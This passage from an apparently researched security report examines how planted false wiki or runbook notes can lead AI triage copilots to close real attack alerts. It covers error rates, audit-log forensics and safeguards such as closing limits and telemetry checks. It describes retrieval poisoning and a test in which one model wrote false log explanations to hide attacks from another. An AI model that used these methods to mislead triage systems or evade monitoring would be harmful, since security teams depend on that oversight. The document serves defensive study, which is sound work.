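Copilots have a clearer advantage in record-keeping. The university team's assistant logged its prompts, answers, tool use and evidence. With such a log, a company that discovers a false page can look up which closures relied on it. Human analysts often record much less. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, only 22 of 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation, so a ticket may not show what the analyst relied on, or whether they had read the wiki.

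### Errors without a planted note

Copilots and human analysts both miss attacks even when nobody has tried to deceive them. In the simulated environment of Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, detection software found 39 attack cases and passed the alerts to a language model. With no planted text, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the cases (31%), and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did so for 17 (44%). The models also removed about 90% of the false alarms, so a company that looked only at the shorter queue might think the system was working well.

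Giving Gemini 4 tools to investigate with lowered its losses to nine cases, or 23%, but let through almost three times as many false alarms. Other tests give quite different figures. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini judged 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts. It missed only seven of the attacks but wrongly flagged 18 of the harmless alerts. A single error rate for "AI triage" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model and test produced it.

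There is less data on human analysts. Two of the six cases that Moosmann and colleagues used were real attacks, and 12 analysts judged each one. Of those 24 decisions, four were wrong and one was blank. Four in 24 is 17%, the same as the miss rate for unaided analysts in the first row of Bono's results, but with so few decisions the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 36%. Security software had already blocked both attacks, which may have made them look less urgent.

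These results can't rank people against models, because the tasks were too different, but they do show that each reader needs its own baseline.

### Twenty attack alerts

An invented example shows what decides the comparison. An intruder's note covers 20 real attack alerts. Analysts open the page for 30% of the alerts and believe the note 60% of the time when they read it. A copilot retrieves it 95% of the time but, because it usually checks the telemetry, believes it only 20% of the time. If a reader who believes the note always closes the alert, then

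wrongful closures = alerts × chance of reading the note × chance of believing it

For the analysts this gives 20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 3.6, and for the copilot 20 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 3.8. The copilot sees the note three times as often and believes it a third as often, so the results are almost equal. Changing one input at a time gives a very different picture:

| Change | Analysts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
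| None | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Analysts open the page 60% of the time | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Analysts open the page 10% of the time | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Copilot retrieves the note 50% of the time | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Copilot believes the note 5% of the time | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Copilot believes the note 50% of the time | 3.6 | 9.5 |

With the original figures for the analysts, the copilot does worse than they do whenever it accepts more than about 19% of the notes it retrieves. That rate is probably the most important unknown, since acceptance of false claims ranged from almost none to all in the tests described earlier. For people, the main unknown is how often they open the page. A team of beginners who follow every runbook could be more exposed than a copilot that has to check the alert history.

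The example so far assumes that both readers would have escalated all 20 alerts without the note. If a reader would have missed a share m anyway, the note can add closures only among the rest:

extra closures = alerts × (1 − m) × chance of reading × chance of believing

The next table uses the miss rates of Bono's unaided analysts, Gemini 4 and the agent that Tsegai and colleagues redesigned. These rates come from different tasks, so the results are only an illustration. The results also depend on the assumption that a reader is equally likely to believe the note on easy and hard alerts.

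| Reader | Missed without the note | Added by the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, m = 17% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Copilot, m = 31% | 6.2 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Copilot, m = 3.1% | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The copilot with the 31% miss rate misses the most attacks overall, but the note adds less to its errors than to the analysts' because it already missed so many without the note. The note causes almost all of the errors made by the better copilot, which misses the fewest attacks. Planted notes could therefore account for a larger share of missed attacks as triage agents improve in other ways.

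A human reviewer would reduce the damage. In Bono's trial, analysts missed 46% of false "harmless" verdicts. If a reviewer missed the same share of the 3.8 closures in the original example, about 1.7 would remain. If the reviewer missed only 17%, as people working without AI did, about 0.6 would remain.

Average error rates don't show the effect of repeating the same mistake. An intruder may set off several alerts and need all of them closed, since a single escalation could expose the whole intrusion. If different analysts judge three alerts independently, the chance that the note gets all three closed is 0.18³, or about 0.6%. For a copilot whose decisions were equally independent, the chance would be about 0.7%. But if there is a 20% chance that the note misleads the copilot every time, and otherwise it never does, and a misled copilot closes each alert 95% of the time, the chance is 0.20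 × 0.95³, or about 17%.

Real copilots probably fall somewhere between those two figures. When Canale ran flash-lite twice on the same 169 alerts, it gave each alert the same verdict both times, whereas Gemini 4 sometimes changed its verdict between runs. But consistent verdicts on the same alert don't prove that a model would treat one note the same way on three different alerts. Agent design also matters. Tsegai and colleagues compared five designs that used the same model, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five. A second copilot of a different design might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, though less reliably if both read the same false page.

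Human decisions aren't fully independent either. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, standard procedures are meant to make every analyst respond to a given incident in a similar way. A false runbook could therefore mislead a whole team. An analyst who accepts a false note will probably accept it again later in the same shift, but someone on the next shift may know the server well enough to question the note.

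## How can a planted edit be found?

A planted edit usually leaves two traces. The wiki keeps a dated version of the page under the name of the account that edited it, and the copilot may keep a list of the documents it read before it closed an alert. Investigators look for an edit to a page that the copilot then read. Their chances depend heavily on what the company chose to log before the intrusion, because it can't create most of these records afterwards. Nobody seems to have published an account of such a search after a real breach, so the success rate is unknown.

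### Page versions and audit logs

Confluence keeps a version history for each page and separate audit logs. The version history holds the text, so an investigator who already suspects a page can see who changed which sentence. An audit log lists events and, if those include page edits, can show everything one account changed across thousands of pages.

Confluence's own audit log doesn't include page edits on any plan. It covers changes to things like spaces, accounts and permissions, while edits are recorded in the version history, according to Atlassian's *View the audit log*. Atlassian also offers an organisation-wide audit log, but it includes everyday Confluence activity only for customers with Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium, a security subscription, according to *What activities does the audit log include?* Atlassian's examples of this activity are viewing and creating pages, and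 edits presumably count too.

| Subscription | Changes by Confluence administrators | Everyday activity, such as viewing and editing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Free, without Guard | Not logged | Not logged |
| Standard or Premium, without Guard | Confluence's own log | Not logged |
| Guard Standard | Confluence's own log | Not logged |
| Guard Standard with Cloud Premium | Both logs | Not logged |
| Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium | Both logs | Organisation log |

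A company in one of the middle rows still has its page versions, but must collect the edits page by page, probably with a script. Upgrading after a breach doesn't recover earlier events, according to Atlassian's *View audit log activities*. The organisation log goes back at most a year. That covers most intrusions, but not the start of an average BRICKSTORM case, which lasts 393 days. According to Atlassian's *In-app data settings*, an administrator can also leave page titles out of the log, which would make a list of edits much harder to use.

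Investigators comparing two versions should read the highlighted differences and not rely on an AI summary. A planted note may be one sentence on a long page, and a summary could easily leave it out. In February 2026, Atlassian released a new version history with a summary by its Rovo assistant. Mir (2026), in *How to see very precise changes in version history*, complained that the summary wasn't precise enough and that a banner described the changes as too small to show. An Atlassian employee replied that the red and green highlighting was still there, possibly further down the page.

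Versions can also be deleted, and in Confluence Data Center, the edition that customers host themselves, they can't be restored, according to Atlassian's *Page History and Page Comparison Views*. Confluence doesn't renumber the remaining versions, though, so a jump from version 11 to 13 shows that version 12 is missing. Atlassian's *Audit Log Events in Confluence* lists version deletions at the "Advanced" logging level and ordinary page edits at "Full", the more detailed level.

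Data Center keeps all versions by default, but Atlassian's *Set retention rules to delete unwanted data* describes rules that remove old ones by age or number. If a rule keeps only the latest five, five ordinary edits to a busy runbook are enough to remove an earlier version. A false sentence in it would survive in the later versions, but the record of who added it would not. Confluence Cloud has no such expiry, according to a reply to Hedinger (2026), in *Does Confluence has time-limit versioning?*

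SharePoint also keeps versions that staff can compare. If a user deletes one, it goes to the site's recycle bin, where it can be recovered for a limited time. Automatic thinning of old versions is a bigger problem for investigators. According to SmiKar, a software vendor, new document libraries by default keep every version for 30 days (up to 500), then one an hour until day 60 and one a day until day 180.

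Trimming a document's version history can make an innocent colleague look like the author of a planted edit. Suppose a runbook's owner edits it at 9 a.m., an intruder adds a false sentence at 3 p.m., and a colleague fixes a typo the next morning. Microsoft gives the first version of a day as an example of what the system preserves. If the system later keeps only the first version from each day, the false sentence first appears in the colleague's version.

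Microsoft's audit service, Purview, records who modified a file and when. It also logs views, which can show which pages an intruder studied. But it doesn't record which words changed, according to a reply to lfk73 (2025), in *Purview and auditing file modifications*. Investigators also can't use it to count edits, because Microsoft waits five minutes before logging another change by the same person to the same document.

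An administrator who wants to hide something could shorten the time a system keeps its logs, as Sharp did at Ubiquiti. Confluence's own log has a minimum retention period of 31 days, and a weekly clean-up deletes entries older than the new limit. Purview is safer in this respect because Microsoft doesn't apply a new retention policy to records it has already stored.

Ticket systems vary more in what they record. Jira's ticket history usually shows the old and new values of a changed field, but an edited comment may show only that somebody edited it. Jira's audit log doesn't track ticket updates or views, according to Atlassian's *Auditing in Jira applications*. ServiceNow normally keeps old and new values for fields where the company has switched auditing on, and stores comments and work notes as separate dated "journal" entries. Because so much depends on configuration, the best check is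 to edit a harmless test ticket and see what record remains.

| System | Edited text kept? | Viewing logged? | How long | What an administrator can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence Cloud, page versions | Yes | No | No built-in expiry | Individual versions |
| Confluence Cloud, organisation log | No | With Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium | Up to a year | Page titles, by a setting |
| Confluence Data Center, page versions | Yes | No | All by default, or by age or number | Versions and whole pages, for good |
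| Jira, ticket history | Usually, for fields | With Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium, in the organisation log | Usually as long as the ticket | Usually whole tickets |
| SharePoint, file versions | Yes | No | Thinned after 30 days by default | Versions, with a period for recovery |
| Microsoft Purview | No | Yes | 180 days (Standard); a year for SharePoint (Premium); ten years with an add-on | Can shorten retention of future records |
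| ServiceNow, field audit and journal | Usually, where auditing is on | Not normally | Set by the company | Usually tickets and journal entries |

### What a copilot records about its reading

In June, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved. They then check what the system accessed, and only then weigh warning signals such as a suspected prompt injection. This order also works for planted notes, but investigators need each document's edit history as well, because the copilot's records can show that it read a page but normally won't show who last changed it.

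The most useful field in Microsoft's audit records is AccessedResources. According to Microsoft, it lists all the files, emails and other items a copilot accessed for a request, with their names and addresses. It can also flag an item in which Microsoft detected an embedded instruction, but a planted note wouldn't normally trigger that flag.

The record identifies the document but doesn't contain its text. To work out which version the copilot read, investigators have to compare the time of the request with the page history and allow for any delay in updating the index.

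This list can be empty or incomplete. Microsoft's general page on auditing describes the logging as automatic, but an administrator must enable it for Security Copilot, so a company should check the setting. Microsoft's examples of listed items all come from its own office products. A company that connects Security Copilot to an index of Confluence pages should therefore test whether those pages appear by name.

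Investigators can also search in the wrong place. According to Microsoft, one table that security teams use to search Copilot activity stays empty unless the company has deployed Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps. An empty result may only mean that the product isn't deployed, so investigators can test the table by searching for activity that should appear there, such as their own use of the copilot that morning.

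The logging itself can be faulty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap that let users get Microsoft 365 Copilot to use a file without the audit record naming it. Microsoft closed the gap by August 2025, and in the blog's test after the fix, the records listed the files correctly. Records from before the fix may be incomplete.

The audit log also leaves out the full text of questions and answers. Under Microsoft's playbook, investigators get that text from two other Purview tools, the trade publication TechInformed reports. One of them, DSPM for AI, needs its own policies in place first. Without the text, investigators may know that the copilot opened a page but not whether it relied on that page for its verdict.

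Investigators also have limited time, because Microsoft keeps Security Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, even for customers whose Premium service keeps SharePoint records for a year. Mandiant's median espionage case lasted 122 days. If an intruder planted a note on the first day and the intrusion was discovered on day 122, investigators would have 58 days left to export the earliest relevant records.

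### From the intrusion window to the affected alerts

With these records, a search can run in this order:

1. Fix the intrusion window. It starts at the intruder's earliest known access, with some margin, and ends when the intruder lost access. The window for alerts is longer and runs until somebody corrects the false text.
2. List every edit in the window by compromised accounts, by accounts the intruder created, and by integrations whose credentials the intruder could have used. This includes tickets, closure reasons and the copilot's own settings as well as wiki pages.
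3. List the documents that the copilot read or cited when it closed alerts.
4. Keep the documents that are on both lists, and only those closures that happened after the edit had reached the copilot.
5. Compare the text before and after each remaining edit.
6. Test each new claim against telemetry, the alert history and approval records.
7. Save the evidence, then correct the page and every copy of it in the index.
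8. Reopen the alerts that the copilot closed while the false text was live.

If no record can settle a claim in step 6, somebody has to ask the system's owner. Asking by phone or in person is safer, because an intruder who reads staff chat and email, as Scattered Spider does, could learn from a written question which note the team has found. If the owner is a suspect, the team needs a second person who knows the system.

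Old claims may be impossible to test. If a note from March describes nightly alerts and the company keeps its alert history for 90 days, nobody can check the note against that history in December. The team can still check whether the server has raised such alerts in the last 90 days, but this is weaker evidence because a job that caused them in March may have stopped since.

In step 7, restoring the old version is better than deleting the false one. Confluence Data Center restores a page by making a copy of the old version current, so the false version stays in the history as evidence. The team then has to check that the copilot no longer retrieves the false text, for example by asking it the question the note answered. That test won't find a ticket that repeats the claim in other words, so the team also needs to search tickets for the server name and the alert.

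A quicker search is often possible if the team discovered the intruder by some other means and has reconstructed part of what they did. Suppose the team knows of 12 actions, nine of which raised alerts, and the copilot closed four of those alerts. The team can look up what the copilot read for those four and check the full history of perhaps three or four pages. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require knowing which account made the edit. It can't find a note that covered an action nobody has discovered, so the longer search is still necessary.

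### Thirty thousand edits

The search is hardest when the team doesn't know all the accounts the intruder used, because any edit made while the intruder had access could then be the planted one. In an invented company, staff and software made 30,000 edits in that time, 400 of them to pages that the copilot cited when it closed alerts. Of those 400 edits, 60 call something harmless, expected or approved, and six of the 60 came from people who don't normally work on that page.

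| Edits left to read | Number | Time at five minutes each | What the search could now miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in the window | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | Edits before the supposed start, deleted versions, text outside the wiki |
| To pages cited in closures | 400 | 33 hours | Pages the copilot read without citing, gaps in its log |
| Calling something harmless | 60 | 5 hours | Claims in other words, removed warnings, changed inventory entries |
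| By unusual authors | 6 | 30 minutes | Edits from the usual author's account, insiders, trusted integrations |

The citation filter cuts the reading by almost 99%, but it also leaves out planted notes that no alert has led the copilot to yet. The copilot hasn't closed any alerts because of those notes, so the search for them can wait a few days. The team still has to find them, because one could hide the intruder's next visit.

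The wording filter can easily miss a planted edit. An inventory entry like the one in the vulnerability-scanner case may contain no reassuring words, and an edit can also mislead by deleting a sentence that told staff to escalate. The filter therefore has to check both added and deleted text. A language model could help sort the 400 edits, but it should only flag changes that make an alert easier to dismiss. If it also assesses whether the claims are true, it may classify the planted one as true.

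The author filter is the riskiest, because an intruder with the server owner's password would look like the usual author. To put rough numbers on this, suppose a planted edit has a 90% chance of passing the citation filter, a 90% chance of passing the wording filter and a 50% chance of coming from an unusual author. If these chances are independent, then

P(found among the 6) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 41%

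P(found among the 60) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

P(found among the 400) = 90%

The last filter saves four and a half hours but halves the chance of success, so after a serious breach it makes more sense to read the six first and then the other 54. Reading the remaining 340 takes another 28 hours and raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, which may be worth it at a bank but probably isn't at a small firm. These figures assume that the reader recognises a false note on sight, which is optimistic because the five minutes must include a check of the telemetry.

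The 60 edits will also contain honest mistakes. If 5% of such notes are false for ordinary reasons, the team should expect about three false notes even if the intruder never touched the wiki. Each still needs correcting, and each may have led to a real alert being closed.

### False alarms, new pages and busy software

Most unusual authors have an ordinary reason to edit a page, such as being new to the team, covering for a colleague on holiday or tidying up after a reorganisation. Filtering for unusual authors also works poorly on neglected pages. If a payroll server's page has had three editors in four years, nearly anyone who edits it will count as unusual. Comparing the edit with the person's job and with where they logged in from helps, since a server administrator's first edit to a server page is less odd than a salesperson's.

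A high volume of edits is also a poor sign of planted notes. Someone who changes 80 pages in an afternoon is more likely to be renaming a server, and a careful intruder needs only one edit. Copilot activity is similarly hard to interpret. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, but warns that keen users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern.

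New pages have no earlier version to compare against, so a script that looks only for differences between versions may skip them. Investigators should treat the whole text of a new page as a change and ask why the page exists. A new page about a server that already has one is suspicious, although duplicate pages are common in large wikis.

Comments are also easy to miss because they don't create a new version of the page, and Confluence Data Center logs them separately, at the "Full" level. Some connectors copy only the body of a page, so the copilot may not see comments at all. The company can check by putting a harmless comment with an unusual word on a test page and asking the copilot about it after the next index update.

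Legitimate AI agents will probably make this search harder over time. RightStar, which compiles Atlassian's product announcements, lists a February 2026 feature for assigning work to AI agents in Jira. If agents made 20,000 of the 30,000 edits, excluding their edits would cut the list by two thirds. But that could miss a planted edit, because an intruder may be able to direct an agent's edits, as AppOmni did in ServiceNow.

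Reviewers can find a planted edit more easily by grouping identical changes. If an agent replaced the same phone number on 5,000 pages, one person can approve that change once. Reviewers can then read the edits that don't fit any group, especially a sentence about an alert written by an agent that normally updates phone numbers.

Investigators also need to know whose request the agent was carrying out. For customers with Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium, Atlassian records whether an app made a call on its own account or on behalf of a user. In Purview, the author app@sharepoint means an application made the change, and other fields may show which one. Some agents don't authenticate the person using them. Microsoft's playbook flags these agents because their activity is hard to attribute to anyone, TechInformed reports.

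### When the copilot kept no list

Some copilots don't record what they retrieve, and some companies have never turned that logging on. Without those records, the citation filter can't be used, and the invented company would have to sort 30,000 edits by wording and author alone.

The team can sometimes work out what the copilot must have read. This is easiest when the system selects documents by a fixed method, as Elastic's workflow does when it looks up recent cases on the same detection rule. Anyone with the case records can then recreate the list of cases for an old alert, provided the original closure reasons haven't been changed or deleted.

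What a copilot retrieved is harder to reconstruct if it searches by similarity. The team can restore a backup of the index from the right date, run the same query and see which passages rank highest. The result is only approximate if the vendor has since changed the search software or the model that compares texts. Without a backup, the team can list, for each closed alert, the pages and tickets that name the machine involved. For a payroll server, this may be two pages and a few tickets, which the team can read in full.

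The copilot's reasons for closing alerts can also help find a planted note, since a copilot that relied on one will often have repeated it. The team can search for closures that mention a "documented" or "known" false alarm, then look for the document itself. If the document can't be found, the team should look for a deleted page.

If none of this works, the team can still re-examine the closed alerts from the machines the intruder used. Checking 200 of them may be quicker than searching the whole wiki for the reason they were closed.

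### Reopening the alerts

Suppose one of the six edits turns out to be false. The copilot had cited that page in closing 45 alerts, 38 of them after the edit reached the index. Those 38 have to go back into the queue, along with any alerts closed on the basis of a ticket that repeated the claim, say another nine. At half an hour each, the 47 alerts take about 24 hours to review. The seven alerts closed before the edit reached the index can stay closed unless something else casts doubt on them.

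Rerunning the copilot without the note quickly shows which alerts to review first. If a verdict changes to "suspicious", the note probably mattered, and an analyst should start with that alert. An unchanged verdict doesn't clear an alert, so a person should still review all 47. Gemini 4's miss rate in Canale's simulation was 31%. If four of the 47 alerts were real attacks and the copilot had an independent 31% chance of missing each one, it would catch all four only about 23% of the time (0.69⁴).

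That person should preferably not see the old verdict. It could sway them, as the agent's wrong verdicts swayed analysts in Bono's trial, especially if it cites a page that looked official at the time. A colleague can copy the alert and its telemetry into a new case and leave out the old reasoning.

The team should also correct the old closure record. A system that reads only the closure code may miss a note that the verdict was withdrawn, so the team should save the original and then change the code too.

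For some alerts the telemetry will have expired, so an analyst can't confirm that they were harmless. Closing them again as false alarms would put unsupported claims back into the history. It is better to record them as unresolved and check what the same machines and accounts did in the following days, since some of those logs may survive.

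## What limits the damage once a false note has been retrieved?

A search for planted edits usually starts after the copilot has closed the alert. Other safeguards apply while the copilot is deciding, to keep it from closing an alert on the basis of a retrieved note alone. The safeguard with the best evidence is limiting which alerts a copilot may close. Instructing a model to check claims helps when it has something to check them against, but filtering incoming documents does little against a plain false statement. Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards on a false wiki note about a real alert, so their value here is partly inferred.

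### Limits on closing authority

In the simulated company of Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, software gives each alert a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the suspicious signals about the same person, machine or service and those linked to it. The full pipeline then applies fixed rules:

1. Alerts about rare, severe events, such as a program escaping from its container, go straight to analysts.
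2. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go straight to analysts, and the model never sees them.
3. Gemini 4 judges the rest. It can close an alert only with a "benign" verdict and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.
4. All other alerts go to analysts.

Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated environments, then on three new ones generated after the configuration was final. An attack counts as lost if the model closes every alert about it.

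| | First three environments | Three fresh environments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Reached analysts whatever the model's verdict | 102 | 105 |
| Depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Lost | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day, without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False alarms a day, with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the fresh environments, which are the fairer test, the model lost 17% of the attacks whose detection depended on it. With only 23 such cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 39%. The pipeline as a whole lost only 3% of detected attacks, because about 80% of them did not depend on the model for detection.

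Canale also had a second model try to hide seven attacks from the pipeline by writing false explanations into log fields, with four attempts per attack. It hid none of them, although with only seven cases the true success rate could be as high as 41%. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but the attack had raised another alert that the second model's text couldn't reach.

A wiki note might get around that last protection, because a copilot may retrieve a note about a server for every alert on that server, whereas text in a log field affects only alerts that include the event. The first two rules should be harder to get around, because the model has no control over those alerts and the wiki doesn't affect the risk score. An analyst who receives such an alert may still read the false note. Rules about closing alerts also don't help with an attack that raises no alert. In the first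 three environments, the pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of the types its detection rules had not been tuned for.

### Why stated confidence is a weak gate

The confidence requirement in rule 3 is the weakest part of this design, because a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. Canale tried two versions of a small model in place of Gemini 4, one trained for longer than the other. Both gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had used that number. One failed against 15 of the 25 attacks, and the other failed against none.

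The larger models varied their confidence, but not very usefully. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). A perfect score is 0, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

False text can also make a model more confident. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading. In *NOVA* (2026), two small models were about as confident when given a correct passage and a false one that contradicted it as when given the correct passage alone. These are older models, but a planted note likewise gives a copilot a neat, false explanation.

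Even an accurate 0.9 would be a low bar. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes setting the bar by cost, using probabilities corrected against past results, and escalating whenever uncertainty is high. In the simplest version, an alert should go to an analyst when the probability of an attack is at least

t = cost of a review / (cost of a review + cost of a missed attack)

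Closing an alert that has a 10% chance of being an attack makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than nine times as much as a review. A missed attack costs most companies far more than that. But correcting the model's probabilities against past results doesn't protect against planted notes, because those results come from ordinary alerts. If a planted note leads the model to rate an attack as routine, the corrected probability will also be too low.

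### Asking the model what it has checked

Park and colleagues tested a prompt that told their agent to distinguish claims it could verify using the material in front of it from claims it couldn't. In five problems where the agent had always adopted the false claim, adoption fell to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked the claim as unverified and went back to working from the program's source code.

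This result is much better than those from the earlier general-knowledge tests, where prompts urging caution sometimes made models accept more false answers. One likely reason is that this prompt requires evidence for each claim, but five problems are too few to be sure. The agent could also consult source code. Without such evidence, the prompt can make an agent more cautious but can't supply the right answer.

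This limitation matters less in triage, where escalating is a safe default. A copilot that marks the note "this host always alerts" as unverified can escalate the alert without knowing whether the note is true. But the prompt achieves nothing if the copilot writes "unverified" in its report and closes the case anyway.

Park and colleagues also had agents compare several sources. This substantially reduced adoption of false documents when correct ones were available, but failed when there were none, as is likely for a payroll server with one wiki page. They say, but didn't test, that an attacker could adapt to either defence, for instance by planting several documents that agree.

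A second model that challenges the first one's conclusion may not help either. In the improved triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues built, one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it using only the evidence, and a third decides. In the main test, the third model overruled the first 31 times. It was correct each time, but every change was from "attack" to "harmless". The test therefore includes no case where a challenge led the agent to catch an attack that the first model had dismissed, which is what a defence against a planted note would need to do. In another test, all three models dismissed a real attack because they relied on the same incomplete search.

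### Filters on incoming runbooks

The assistant built by Patel and colleagues checks each runbook against a short list of patterns typical of embedded instructions, and rejects matching runbooks before they reach the model. The filter stopped the test runbook in all 80 analyses that used it. But the patterns and the runbook were the same each time, so the result was bound to be the same too, and 80 runs are no more informative than one. Patel and colleagues say that a more subtly worded instruction would pass.

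This filter would miss a planted note, as would the instruction detectors described earlier, but it is worth having because it stops crude attacks and requires almost no resources.

Extra layers of defence add less protection when they miss the same false notes. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that combines a filter, a consistency check across passages and a vote among models. It cut the success rate of a standard attack from 79% to 1%, but did not withstand an attacker who adapted to it. The paper attributes this to a tendency for defences that judge the retrieved passages as a group to fail together. Three layers that each miss 10% of false notes let through one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same notes. A check against telemetry is more independent, because the person who wrote the note usually can't write the telemetry.

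### Notes suggest checks, telemetry closes alerts

These results point to a rule for copilots that can close alerts:

- A note may suggest what to check.
- The copilot may close the alert only if records that the note's author couldn't have changed explain this particular activity.
- If it finds no such records, it escalates and marks the note's claim as unchecked.
- The verdict shows who last edited the note, that person's role and the date of the edit.

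A simple test is whether the alert could still be closed if someone deleted the note. Bilal and colleagues propose something similar for operations agents in general, requiring evidence and independent gates for each level of authority. They also found less evidence that agents operate safely as their authority increases. Nobody seems to have tested the rule above as a whole.

On the payroll server, the note says that this host always raises the credential-theft alert. That could be true, for example because of a nightly antivirus scan. The copilot treats the note as a reason to look at these records:

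| What the copilot checks | If an antivirus scan caused the alert | If the intruder caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The same alert on earlier nights | Yes, at about the same time | None |
| The program | Signed by the antivirus maker, present on other servers | Unknown, found only here |
| The account that started it | The scanner's own service account | An employee's account |
| Where the activity came from | A scheduled task on the server | A workstation never used to administer it |
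| Result | Close, citing the records | Escalate |

The true note is still useful because it gives the copilot a nightly pattern to look for. The copilot should read these records from a central store where possible, since an intruder who controls the server may be able to alter the logs kept on it.

If the note says instead that the server's owner has confirmed a test, there may be no record to check. The alert then goes to an analyst, who sees that someone in sales wrote the note six days ago and phones the owner.

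The author and role are mainly for that analyst. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) found that models ignored information about a source's reliability, even when the prompt told them to use it. Software, rather than the model, should also fill in these details from the page history and the personnel system, because models can cite the wrong evidence. In 25 analyses of one network fault, Patel and colleagues' model never cited the line that showed the cause, even when it named the cause correctly.

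Some products would need changes to support this. Datadog's documented form for adding situational context to its security agent has fields for a title, description, status and expiry date, but none for the author or their role.

The displayed details can also mislead, for instance when an intruder has used the owner's stolen password. A note's age is hard to interpret, because a note from last week is more likely to be part of a current intrusion and one from three years ago is more likely to be out of date.

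The rule also fails when the telemetry looks normal. An intruder who takes over the antivirus service account may match several rows of the "harmless" column. An insider who can alter session records, as Sharp did at Ubiquiti, could make them match the note.

### Extra alerts and slower triage

The main drawback of limiting when a model can close an alert is that more harmless alerts reach analysts. In the first three of Canale's environments, Gemini 4 without these limits would have missed four more attacks over the four and a half days scored, but raised 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. The limits therefore added roughly three false alarms for each extra attack caught. That ratio would be much higher in a real company, where attacks are much rarer than in these environments, which had about 49 a day among 200 employees.

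The agent built by Tsegai and colleagues, which needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than earlier designs did, escalated 18.4% of alerts, while those designs escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. Of the roughly 230 alerts it sent to analysts, only about 12 were false alarms. But the harmless alerts in that test were mostly routine events such as successful mail logins, which may be easier to clear than an odd program on a payroll server.

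For a rule about notes, the extra work depends on how often telemetry can confirm a true note:

extra alerts = closures × share that rest on a note × share that telemetry can't confirm

Suppose a copilot closes 1,000 alerts a day and relies on a note for 300 of them. If telemetry can't confirm 10% of those 300 closures, analysts get 30 more alerts a day, or five hours of work at ten minutes each. If it can't confirm 40%, they get 120 more, or 20 hours. A company with poor logs may not have enough analyst time to review every unconfirmed closure until it improves its logs.

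Machine time is a smaller problem. Tsegai and colleagues' agent took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest earlier design cost 1.6 cents. Most of the extra computation may be unnecessary. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first model alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as all three models together, and processed less than a fifth as much text, but it raised five false alarms instead of one.

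Waiting for a person to review alerts slows the response to attacks. Canale simulated that response under three policies. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the model acted on its own verdicts, it missed many attacks and the company contained only 17, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with six reviews a day. The third policy raised the confidence the model needed before isolating anything from 80% to 95%, which cut mistaken isolations from 2 a day to 1.3.

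### When context alone should decide

There is a good case for letting the copilot keep using notes to decide routine alerts. Most notes are presumably true, and attacks are rare. Elastic's large gain in agreement with its analysts came from this kind of context. Some facts also leave no record, such as a contractor's arrangement to work late this week. Under the strict rule, the copilot would escalate the resulting alert every night, and analysts would soon approve it without looking.

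Context also helps models catch attacks. When Canale removed information about people's roles, usual hours and devices, the share of attacks that flash-lite passed to analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. Hiding local knowledge from the copilot would therefore be a mistake, and the rule restricts only the effect that knowledge can have by itself.

Analysts can't apply the strict rule everywhere, even though the cost formula seems to favour it. If a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $1 million, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 100,000, so analysts would have to review nearly everything. Confirming true notes would take time away from real attacks elsewhere in the queue.

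A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict rule to alerts that could indicate a serious attack, such as credential theft, and to alerts on important machines, such as payroll servers and the systems that control accounts. Elsewhere, a note could be enough to close an alert if only a few people can edit the note and the alert's risk score is low. Analysts could review a random sample of these closures without seeing the copilot's reasoning.

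Rechecking a sample of closed alerts works best against a note that affects many alerts. Suppose analysts recheck 5% of closures and recognise 83% of the attacks they see, as the unaided analysts did in Bono's trial. If a planted note leads to 20 wrongful closures, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.83)^20, or about 57%. If the intruder needs the note to work only once, the chance is about 4%, so alerts that could be decisive on their own belong under the strict rule.

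### What expiry dates fix

Expiry dates take outdated notes out of use, like the one about a vulnerability scanner whose address later passed to an ordinary server. They also limit how long a planted note stays in use after the intruder has gone. If every note expires after 90 days, a forgotten one can't still be leading the copilot to close alerts two years later.

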